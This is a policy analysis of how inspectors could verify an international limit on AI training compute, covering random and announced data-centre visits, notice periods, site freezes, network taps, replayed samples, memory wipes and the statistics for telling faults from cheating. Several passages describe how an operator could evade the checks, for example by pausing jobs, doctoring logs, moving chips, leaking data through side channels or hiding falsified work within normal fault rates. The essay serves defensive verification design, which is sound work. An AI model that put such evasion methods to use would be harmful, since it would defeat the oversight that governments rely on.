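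Despite the Chilean result on frequent visits, it makes more sense to keep inspecting data centres frequently and change what the inspectors look at each time. The Chilean ban lasted only a month, so less frequent visits could keep vendors from learning the inspectors' routine until the ban was nearly over. A compute agreement would last for years, and the host would learn the routine even if visits were less frequent.

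### When announced dates are better

Announcing inspections is sometimes better than keeping them secret. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) illustrates this with speeding drivers. If there are few police, it is better to announce where they are, because then at least nobody speeds on those roads. If police are plentiful, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy is better because drivers will obey the law everywhere.

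The same reasoning gives a rough test for a data centre. With four random visits a year, the chance of a visit on any day is 1 in 91, so a secret schedule deters an operator only if the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from 91 days of violation. If the penalty is smaller, the operator will cheat every day, whereas announced visits would at least produce four honest days a year. But those four days achieve very little if the job resumes after each visit, so strengthening the penalty or adding visits is a better response to a weak penalty than publishing the dates.

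Inspectors who are short of staff could instead concentrate their visits. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and finds support in Belgian traffic data. A month of daily visits to a few randomly chosen data centres could deter cheating there, even if the same number of visits spread over every site would deter nobody. The strategy is weaker for data centres than for roads, because a state can move a job to another data centre more easily than a driver can move to another road.

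Whether inspections should be random also depends on what they are meant to encourage. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study a worker whose effort can bring about a breakthrough or prevent a breakdown. They find that predictable inspections are best when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Complying with a compute limit is much closer to preventing a breakdown, which favors random inspections.

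The strongest reasons for announcing a date are practical. A full chip count takes many inspectors, who need flights and hotels, and the operator has to move customers' jobs and provide technicians to open the servers. A host that has weeks to prepare can do this cheaply and has less reason to see the visit as hostile. Notice also does less harm to a count than to a search for forbidden jobs. An operator can pause a job for a day, but it cannot hide the absence of 1,000 chips if the inspectors test for replicas and count every site on the same date.

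### A mixed schedule with a draw that both sides can check

A sensible schedule would therefore have a fixed part and a random part. Inspectors would count the chips at every declared site once a year, on an announced date, so no site would go more than a year without a visit. Each site would also have a constant daily chance of a random visit, perhaps higher for sites with more chips but never zero. The IAEA already combines scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice.

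The random part raises a problem of trust. A host whose most important data centre gets three visits in the month of a product launch will suspect that the inspectors chose the dates to cause trouble. The inspectors cannot answer by publishing the dates in advance. They can, however, draw them in a way that the host can check afterwards:

1. The inspectorate picks a long random number, keeps it secret, and gives the host its digital fingerprint. This is a short code that anyone can compute from the number but that does not reveal it.
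2. Once the host has the fingerprint, it supplies a random number of its own.
3. A published formula combines both numbers with the name of a site and a date, and turns them into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 4/365, inspectors visit that site on that date.
4. At the end of the month, the inspectorate reveals its secret number. The host checks it against the fingerprint, recalculates the result for every site and day, and compares the results with the visits that took place.

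The fingerprint prevents the inspectorate from changing its secret number later, and the host's number prevents the inspectorate from picking one that gives convenient dates. The host cannot steer the result either, because it does not know the secret number when it chooses its own. In a multilateral agreement, every party could contribute a number. If a host refused to supply one, the formula could use the result of a public lottery held after the inspectorate had handed over the fingerprint.

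The formula can be public. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an inspector loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, as long as the dates drawn remain secret.

Anyone who steals the secret number will know every date it covers, so it makes sense to use a new one each month. The inspectorate could also split the number among several officials, so that none of them could calculate the dates alone. Storms and cancelled flights will sometimes prevent a visit, and the check will show that it was missed. The inspectorate should record the reason at the time, because an official who wanted to protect a site could otherwise cancel its visits and blame the weather. Visits prompted by a specific suspicion need a separate procedure, because random dates are chosen without regard to evidence.

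### How random visits become predictable again

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable, as they are in American nursing homes. Inspectors give no warning, but the rules require them to visit each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of another inspection was close to zero for roughly the first 35 weeks.

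The homes' staffing and care were accordingly worse after an inspection and improved as the next one approached, and patients were more likely to die during the slack period. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nearly all the extra effort homes made in response to an inspection stopped as soon as it was over.

Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making nursing home inspections unpredictable, without adding any, would save 10% more lives. Under the current timing, it would take 10% more inspections to save that many. However, regulators would know 2.7% less about the homes in an average week, because some homes would go a long time without a visit. A mixed schedule would limit that loss by fixing the number of inspections each year. The researchers found similar cycles in inspections of New York restaurants, mines, public housing and drug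 factories, so the problem is not limited to nursing homes.

A quota would cause the same problem in a compute agreement. If the rules allow exactly four random visits to a site each year and the fourth comes in September, the operator knows there won't be another until January. A minimum gap between visits also gives the operator a period after each one when no random visit can happen, and a maximum gap makes the next visit increasingly certain as the deadline approaches. The parties could instead fix the expected number of visits across all sites and let the number at each site vary.

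Inspecting only during working hours leaves smaller gaps that add up. If inspectors never arrive between Friday evening and Monday morning, the host has about 60 hours free from inspection every week. Over a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in those hours. The draw should therefore include weekends and both countries' public holidays, and the inspectorate has to pay people to be on duty then.

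Travel is harder to disguise. A manager may save on flights by sending a team to three data centres in the same province, but after the first visit the host can expect visits to the other two. The host also knows how many inspectors are in the country. If there are six teams and all are busy, no other site can be inspected until one of them finishes. The inspectorate can base teams near the main clusters of data centres, always keep one in reserve despite the expense, and sometimes send a team back to a site it left the day before.

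People are also poor at choosing randomly. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends automating random security decisions instead of leaving them to individual guards. An inspector who picks dates by hand will tend to avoid back-to-back visits, birthdays and bad weather, and a host who watches for long enough will notice the pattern.

The inspectorate can look for such patterns before the host finds them. Every few months, it could ask an analyst to forecast the next visits from the information a host would have, such as past visits, flight arrivals and the number of teams in the country. If the analyst does better than chance, the planners know which habit to change.

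## Setting the notice period and freezing the site

A randomly chosen inspection date is no surprise if the host learns it a week ahead. How much surprise remains depends on the notice period, which is the time between telling the inspected party which site inspectors will visit and their entry. For some violations, even short notice removes most of the surprise. An operator can pause a forbidden training job in minutes, so two hours' notice is almost as useful for hiding it as two days' notice. Even if inspectors arrive without warning, the operator may have time to pause the job while they get from the gate to the machine room.

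Any usable warning to the operator therefore cuts the chance of catching a 30-day run in progress from 28%, with four random visits a year, to nearly zero. Servers, stored files and rooms take longer to change, so a short notice period can still protect that evidence.

### Why hosts ask for notice

The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the IAEA's standard agreement and the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access. Together they cover most of the reasons a host might give for wanting notice. Inspectors need visas and must follow the site's safety procedures. The state may send escorts. The agency must avoid disrupting the plant and protect commercial secrets.

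Most preparation for an inspection requires no warning at the site. A government can issue visas months ahead and keep escorts on call, and inspectors can do their safety training once a year. Protecting secrets does require warning, because staff have to lock screens, cover equipment and put documents away just before the visit. When the IAEA requests access in the United States under the Additional Protocol, the Commerce Department notifies the site, and a government advance team may help the site identify sensitive technology before the inspectors arrive. A cheating host could use that time and the advance team to hide a violation.

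### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this conflict as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring exposes a secret build-up in a given period, and *λ* the chance that the build-up succeeds in that period. *S* is what the two states together gain from having a deal, and *T* is what the cheat expects to gain by trying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can keep the cheat honest only if

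[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *T*

The bracketed term is the probability that the cheating is discovered, either because the build-up succeeds and everyone can see it or because the monitors notice it before it succeeds. If *T* is half of *S* and *λ* is 10%, then *τ* must be at least 44%.

There is also a maximum level of openness, because inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn about the host's other forces and weak points. Beyond that level, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the maximum is below 44% in the example, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman mention the length of notice as one of the things states could bargain over when they settle how open to be.

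Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that hosts fear exposing weakness as much as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because inspectors might have seen how weak some of its forces were. Coe and Vaynman point out that their cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they find only that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each setting, not that it caused that share of arming. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics also matters, because a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to accept an agreement.

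A commercial data centre looks like one of the easier cases, because a private firm owns it and it usually holds few military secrets. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI chips too, and an army that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. The severity of this trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the rival's spies already know. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would also shorten the notice period, since a data centre that shares a building with an intelligence agency has far more to conceal before a visit.

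### Notice rules in existing agreements

A notice rule has up to three parts: when the government learns of a visit, when the site's staff learn of it, and what may move in between.

| Type of visit | Notice to the country | Notice to the site | Limits on movement before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, one week elsewhere | The notice names the site, so the government can pass it on at once | None in the notice rules |
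| IAEA random routine inspection | None for the individual visit | None | None in the notice rules |
| IAEA complementary access (Additional Protocol) | 24 hours, or two hours or less when inspectors are already at the site for another visit | The notice goes to the government, which informs the site | None in the notice rules |
| Limited-frequency unannounced access at enrichment plants | None needed | Up to two hours before inspectors enter the centrifuge halls | None stated, but the inspectors are already at the plant |
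| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visit to a chemical plant | 48 hours for plants handling chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 2, 120 hours for Schedule 3 | The notice names the site | None |
| New START (US–Russian nuclear treaty) | 32 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry | Inspectors name the site after they arrive in the country | The weapons due for inspection must stay at the site from one hour after inspectors name it |

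The IAEA gives less notice where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. A compute agreement could copy this by giving the shortest notice to the sites with the most chips.

Uranium enrichment plants offer the best model for choosing a notice period. Inspectors need to see whether an operator has rearranged the pipes between centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium, but the centrifuges themselves are secret. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes how six holders of the technology worked on this problem for two and a half years with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They settled on a small number of unannounced visits to the halls, with entry within two hours. That gives staff time to cover a sensitive part but presumably not to re-pipe a hall. A good notice period is long enough to protect secrets but too short to hide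 a violation. Such a period exists for chips and rooms but not for a running job, because an operator can stop the job faster than staff can cover the equipment.

The wording also needs to make clear when the notice period starts. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires plants to admit unannounced inspectors within two hours. The two hours run from the inspectors' arrival in an unofficial English version, but from the announcement in the German text. If inspectors phoned ahead from an airport an hour away, the English version would give the plant an extra hour.

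Two IAEA rules would be mistakes in a compute agreement. Whenever practicable, the agency must periodically tell the state the general periods in which it expects to carry out inspections, including unannounced ones. That would remove much of the benefit of drawing dates at random. The Additional Protocol also limits access to regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, which would leave a data centre free of inspection every night and weekend.

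New START is the only agreement in the table that requires the site to be named late and then frozen. It needed both rules because its inspectors counted missiles and bombers that could leave within hours. Chips are similar in that they are valuable, countable and easy to move by truck. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also sees New START as a precedent for data centres, because the treaty's 18 inspections a year followed a strict procedure and counted specific hardware. New START is no longer a working example, since Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty's only extension, which CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* puts at five years from February 2021, has also run out.

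### What a warning is worth to a data centre

Wasil and colleagues name hiding hardware and doctoring logs as the ways to evade a data centre inspection. How much of either an operator can do depends on how much notice it gets.

| Time since the warning | What a cheating operator could change | What removes the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Stop a job | Records of the chips' work that the inspectorate already holds |
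| Hours | Delete or alter logs, remove a few servers | A site freeze, watched exits, and copies or fingerprints of logs held elsewhere |
| Days | Move many servers, put replicas in their place | Late naming of the site, advance notice of every outgoing chip, tests that a replica fails |
| Weeks | Rebuild rooms, change the power supply, coach staff | Short notice, together with the floor plan and power readings from earlier visits |

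The top row, stopping a job, is the only one that no notice rule can address. The inspectorate can deal with a stopped job if it already holds a committed record of what the chips were doing, meaning a log whose digital fingerprint the operator handed over when it made the log. The inspectorate can still announce the date of the annual chip count, because missing chips will be missing however much warning the operator gets.

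### How a site freeze would work

From the moment the host receives notice, a site freeze requires it to stop moving equipment, including chips, servers and storage drives, and to stop deleting records. The operator also switches off any software that deletes old files automatically. Customers' jobs can keep running.

A one-day freeze would be a small burden on an honest operator. At a site with 100,000 chips of which 2% fail each year, five or six broken chips would wait a day for repair. The extra storage is affordable too. An operator training a trillion-weight model might save it every hour, normally overwriting the previous copy. At about 14 bytes per weight, keeping all 24 copies would take some 336 terabytes, or about a dozen large drives. A week-long freeze would be harder to bear because deliveries and repairs would pile up, which is another reason to keep the notice short.

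The freeze also makes it easier to prove a breach. Logs disappear for many innocent reasons, so an inspector who finds a gap from last month may never learn why. But if the gap begins ten minutes after the notice, the operator has broken a clear rule, whatever the logs contained. The notice should therefore go to the government and the site at the same moment, through a channel that records the time.

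The inspectorate needs to watch the exits until its inspectors arrive, which it can do with live cameras or a guard it employs. The first inspectors to arrive should go to the loading docks before going to the reception desk.

A standing rule about removals would also help. The IAEA's standard agreement requires a state to announce larger exports of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping, so that inspectors can check and seal it. If operators had to give a few days' notice before any chip left a declared site, an operator that trucked out unannounced chips after a warning would be in breach even if inspectors had not yet named the site.

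None of this stops an employee from copying a finished model and sending it out. The freeze can require the operator to keep its own copy and the record of the transfer, but it cannot recover the copy that was sent.

### Naming the site late

Suppose a country has 50 declared sites, each with four random visits a year. The government gets 24 hours' notice of every visit, but inspectors name the site only when the 24 hours are over. A cheating site would hear 200 warnings a year without knowing which four concerned it. If it paused its forbidden job for each one, it would stand idle for

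1 − e^(−200/365) ≈ 42%

of the time. Removing hidden servers 200 times a year would be harder still, and conspicuous.

In a country with only five sites there would be 20 warnings a year, and a cheat that paused for all of them would lose about 5% of its time. Late naming therefore works well in the United States or China but poorly in a country with only a handful of data centres. The inspectorate could keep a team permanently in such a country, so that the government could not use inspectors' flights or border crossings as a reason to ask for notice.

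### Managed access

If notice is short, hosts will want another way to protect their secrets. Managed access lets them do this during the visit. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety rules or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. The state can say in advance where managed access may apply. But the arrangements must still let the IAEA credibly establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location.

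Wasil and colleagues suggest the equivalent for AI. Inspectors could confirm that nobody is running an unauthorised training job without learning exactly what the chips are doing. In a data centre, staff might cover customers' names and switch off screens while inspectors count servers and test a sample.

Inspectors can leave a room unopened if they can confirm that it draws little enough power. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that would escape monitoring under the strictest draft, draw about 16 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. A room that draws much less than that cannot be running a larger group of such chips. Harack and colleagues make the general point that a check which proved compliance and revealed nothing else would involve no trade-off. A power reading comes fairly close to that, although it cannot detect chips that are switched off.

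A cheating host could abuse managed access by declaring large parts of the building secret. The parties could prevent this by requiring hosts to list shielded rooms when they declare the site, so that they cannot add rooms shortly before a visit. Inspectors could then choose a few of these rooms at random, and one or two specially vetted members of the team would enter them. The host would reveal a little of what it wants to protect, without knowing beforehand which part.

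### Trucks at Fallujah

Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when a host delays inspectors and nothing has frozen the site. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reports that the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities every year but almost entirely missed an extensive secret weapons programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and sent in inspectors with much wider powers.

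On 28 June 1991 one team arrived at a military site near Fallujah, and the guards refused to let it in. While the inspectors waited, trucks carrying machines for enriching uranium left by another exit. Inspectors followed and photographed them, and Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In August the Council passed Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's violations, demanded immediate access, and told Iraq to stop moving or destroying weapons-related equipment without the inspectors' consent. This was in effect a freeze, but it came nearly seven weeks after the trucks left.

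The inspectors had good evidence because they watched the exit while guards kept them waiting. Otherwise, they could have reported only the delay. Their photographs showed equipment leaving during that time, which was suspicious whatever explanation Iraq offered.

Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, the year before the invasion, American intelligence agencies still concluded that Iraq was pursuing forbidden weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden things so well before that a lack of evidence did not reassure them.

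A freeze could have helped to tell these two situations apart. A host that only wants to protect secrets can leave everything in place and let inspectors watch the exits while the two sides argue about access, but a host that needs to get machines out of the building can't. The test is imperfect because a government that fears a coup may want to carry out papers about its own security service, and inspectors watching from a distance couldn't tell a box of those from a box of weapons records.

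### What the highest level of audit still lacks

Short-notice inspection also appears in plans for auditing AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. They gave these estimates in January 2026:

| Level | Length of the audit | What it could expose | When it might be feasible |
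|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence, test results that the company picked to look good | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027 |

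The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Level 4 is meant to be good enough for a treaty between the United States and China. It includes short-notice and unannounced building inspections, staff interviews, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden compute. Brundage and colleagues judged Level 4 infeasible when they wrote.

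Inspectors could visit a data centre today, but they would have no way to be sure they had seen everything. An auditor can check every document a company provides and still miss any it left out, and some of the most serious acts, such as carrying a model out on a USB stick, leave hardly any trace. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for all of a company's computing power, so that any hidden model must have been made using a small, known remainder. They also want tamper-evident logs and hardware that can provide proof of what it has run.

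An audit can be out of date the same day, because a company can switch off a safety feature almost instantly. Audits also involve a trade-off between transparency and security. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company followed a rule without revealing its data, but they need too much computation to be practical at large scale.

Level 4 covers far more than a compute agreement would, including how a company makes decisions and whether its safeguards work. An agreement that limited only chips and training runs could omit much of this, but it would still need the accounting and the reliable logs. Without them, inspectors who reach an idle machine room within two hours have no other way to learn what was running there that morning.

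Brundage and colleagues also suggest a low-technology answer, placing auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Resident inspectors need no notice period and can start watching the exits at once. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, so a country with 50 declared sites would need about 500, five times the OPCW's total. The parties could afford resident inspectors at the few largest data centres, where a single day of forbidden work matters most, and rely on short notice and a freeze at the rest.

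## Keeping records between visits

With two hours' notice, an operator can stop a forbidden training job, but can't hide what the chips did last month if someone outside the building already holds proof of it. Reliable records therefore help inspectors more than any improvement to the visit schedule. If inspectors can check everything the chips have done since the last visit, they can find a 30-day training run whenever they come, announced or not.

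Even with records, inspectors must still meet the deadline set by the response window. If they check the records every 90 days, a run that began just after one check may be three months old at the next. But checking records requires no flights or visas, so the inspectorate can do it every day.

Inspectors cannot rely on an ordinary log of what happened between visits, because the operator can rewrite it before they ask to see it. With a committed record, the inspectorate already holds the log's digital fingerprint, so it can detect any later change. But the fingerprint does not prove that the log was true when it was written. To check that, inspectors need evidence that the operator does not control and a way to test whether the chips did the work the log records.

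### Where the evidence can come from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the AI chips | Signed statements of the code and data a chip used | Flaws in the chip, or a maker that the other side distrusts |
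| Network taps | Copies of data passing between machines | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors such as power meters | An estimate of the total work, to compare with the declared work | Low precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie well |
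| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no help from the host | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The chips themselves could supply the most complete record, but only if both sides trusted them, which is hard to achieve with a commercial product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate recording device is easier to replace and can be much simpler.

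### From network traffic to a verdict

The most detailed design for such a device comes from a working draft by MIRI's technical governance team. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes capturing everything and auditing random samples afterwards. The capturing is done by network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. The system would work as follows:

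1. The operator arranges its chips in closed groups, perhaps a few hundred chips each, that can communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable. The tap cuts the traffic into slices and computes a fingerprint of each slice, without interpreting the contents.
2. The fingerprints leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the inspectorate receive the same ones. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
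3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what it claims each slice contains.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data.
5. The data go into a small, isolated computer room at the site, where each party has its own machines. These run the declared calculation again and compare the result with the recorded one.
6. If the machines agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The data stay there.

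Suppose the operator spent Tuesday night training a forbidden model and listed those hours as "answering customers' questions". If inspectors pick a slice from those hours, the operator cannot invent questions and answers, because they would not match the fingerprint. It has to hand over the data that crossed the cable, which the declared model will not reproduce.

The operator might instead list the chips as idle and keep the training inside the closed group, so that almost nothing crosses the cable. A power meter would show the supposedly idle chips drawing full power. If the operator mixed real customer work with hidden training, the chips would take longer or use more power than the declared work needed. Power readings are imprecise, so this check is better at finding large amounts of hidden work than small ones.

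This design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. This matters because, as Cankaya notes, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parties jointly inspect only simple parts without computing logic, such as the fibre splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together.

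The machine that repeats the calculation can be an ordinary, untrusted AI server. A small trusted device gives it the inputs, withholds the recorded answer so that a compromised server can't simply copy it, and compares the two results itself.

The risk that old records will expose a cheat also grows over time, because the inspectorate can recheck last year's fingerprints with better software. A cheating operator therefore has to fool tests that do not exist yet. Rechecking works only while the agreement requires the operator to keep the data.

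### How many slices to check

Suppose that inspectors check a random 0.1% of the slices and that a check always exposes a false one. If the operator has falsified *k* slices, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*k*

This is the calculation used for sampling chips, in reverse. To apply it to a training limit, suppose one slice covers an hour of work by a server with eight H100s, or about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

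| Falsified slices | Computing they could hide | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 95% |
| 88,000 | 10^24 FLOP | Practically 100% |

A run at the lowest proposed ceiling would fill 88,000 slices, and inspectors could expect to pick about 88 of them. That number would be the same whether the run lasted seven hours or seven months, and even if the operator paused it for every visit.

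Inspectors can check less than 0.1% of the work and still expect to find a run of that size. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 10^24 FLOP is about 1% of a month's computing, so 300 random checks a month would find it 95% of the time. The computing needed to repeat the checked work depends on how finely the tap divides the record. If each segment covers one second of a server's work, one server can repeat all 300 in five minutes, whereas hour-long segments would take it 300 hours.

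Fine slices matter because repeating a calculation exactly can take a lot of resources. AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

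With that information, other hardware can imitate the original chip's rounding. An expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned that such imitation can take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. At that rate, if a check covered 300 server-seconds of work, imitating it would occupy one server for five weeks, which a large data centre could easily spare. A check covering 300 server-hours would tie up more than 4,000 servers for a month.

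Sampling also makes it more practical to use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal no data and would remove the need for the isolated computer room. Cankaya starts from a system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove one request to a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 of a data centre's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to make the proofs reproduce a chip's rounding.

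These calculations work best for inference. A group of a few hundred chips can answer questions by itself, and only the questions and answers need to cross the tapped cable. A large training run spreads over many such groups, which exchange enormous amounts of data. Cankaya thinks inspectors would need either to treat a whole training cluster as one closed group or to tap its much faster internal connections, which is harder and more expensive. Inspection would be simpler if most data centres could not train large models.

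### Plan A's inference-only data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would use that approach. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would send auditors to the other's licensed data centres to check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment would take one or two years to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*, whose author has recommended grants to groups building such equipment.

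Plan A would convert a data centre to inference only by limiting the connections between its machines, regularly wiping their memory and replaying samples of their work.

**Bandwidth limits.** During training, machines constantly exchange updates to the model. During inference, they mostly exchange text. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, one full update would take 28 hours, while ordinary training sends updates every few seconds or minutes. The same connection could carry more than a million words a second. (A service that generates video would need a higher limit.)

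*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports MIRI's experiments on real AI chips, which found that limited bandwidth separates training from inference. Limiting bandwidth also protects secrets better than a tap, because inspectors need to know only how much data passes, not what it contains. It also makes full records practical to keep, since a year of traffic at 10 megabytes a second comes to about 315 terabytes, or roughly a dozen large drives.

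The limit slows training without making it impossible. Some training methods exchange updates only occasionally, and it is unclear how well they would work for the largest models.

**Memory wipes.** In training with rare updates, each machine builds up its own progress between updates. Wiping the machine's memory destroys that progress, and the operator may then load only an approved model. To verify the wipe, the inspectorate fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen parts of it back. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch the missing parts from another machine. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while reading another server's memory takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably measure the difference.

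Wipes are still slow. The engineering firm Amodo Design ran its first experiments on H200 chips. For the GB200, a newer Nvidia system, samdorey's *Memory Wipes* puts the time at about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. A weekly wipe would take up one day in seven. Without the disks, the estimate for one GB200 compute tray falls to 43 minutes, so even a daily wipe would take up only 3% of the computing time. The obvious remedy is to keep the disks outside the closed group, behind the tap.

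**Replay**, the commit-and-sample check described above, should show that the data leaving the machines are answers from an approved model. Inspectors would still have to decide which programs to approve, since a program that a company calls inference could include some training. An agreement could require operators to register their inference software as well as their models, and inspectors could compare samples with the registered versions.

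The three measures cover some of one another's gaps, and parts of them exist as prototypes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that governments could securely remove fast connections or limit bandwidth with a year's preparation, and that replay and memory checks are probably workable too. But the prototypes have not yet been tested against a government trying to defeat them. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, one of the plan's creators lists the inference-only conversion among the tasks that need more work.

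### What the record can miss

A tap records only one cable, but information can also leave a building through radio signals, sound and small fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya would block these with enclosures, filters and jamming, and aims to keep leaks below a few kilobits a second, since stopping them entirely is unrealistic. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model of a trillion bytes would take about 250 years, but a short secret, such as a useful training trick, could still get out in a minute.

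Leaks from the isolated computer room are a bigger worry for the host than for the inspectorate. The room contains a foreign government's machines, which work on the host's models and customer data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room is small, perhaps only three racks, so it is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Records also cover only the chips inside the monitored groups. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a tap whose fingerprints are checked by processors from both sides, but it explicitly excludes undeclared chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and no tap would record the rest. A hidden site could also benefit from monitored sites by training its own model on the answers of models running there. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit that benefit. Finding the hidden site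 would require intelligence and challenge inspections.

A state can also practise attacking the monitoring system by buying the same taps, building a copy and testing its methods at home, where failure has no consequences. The parties should therefore hire their own teams to attack the system before they rely on it, and vary the equipment so that one method does not work at every site.

### Telling faults from cheating

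Some slices will fail the check even at honest sites, because a cosmic ray flips a bit, a technician logs the wrong software version, or the checking program has a bug. The agreement will not last long if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat can pass off its violations as faults if they accept every excuse.

The number of mismatches helps to distinguish faults from hidden runs. A site with 100,000 chips produces about 9 million server-hours a month, so checking 0.1% means 9,000 checks. If faults spoil one check in a thousand, inspectors will see about nine mismatches a month at a compliant site. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would add about 88, too many to attribute to random faults.

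A run of 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's post-training limit, would add only about nine mismatches. An honest site would have 18 or more mismatches by chance in about one month out of 200, so across 50 such sites this would happen about three times a year.

If a slice looks suspicious, inspectors could first repeat the check on a second machine to rule out a fault in their own equipment. They could then check 50 slices from the same servers in the hours before and after. A flipped bit should leave the neighbouring slices clean, whereas a training run fills long stretches of the record.

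A cheating site could spread out its work so that the mismatches look like ordinary faults. If it falsified 3,000 server-hours a month, it would add only about three mismatches to the usual nine. But at that rate it would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and larger samples would expose it sooner. With 90,000 checks a month, an honest site would have about 90 mismatches, give or take ten, and the cheating site would have 30 more.

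All this depends on the normal fault rate, which nobody knows yet. The parties would have to measure it in trials before the agreement took effect. A host would have a reason to run its equipment badly during the trials, so that a high rate looked normal later. Holding the trials at several companies' sites or on machines the inspectorate runs itself would make this harder.

Cankaya counts a challenge as failed if the operator cannot produce data that match the fingerprint, whatever the reason. An honest operator can protect itself by keeping a second copy of the data.

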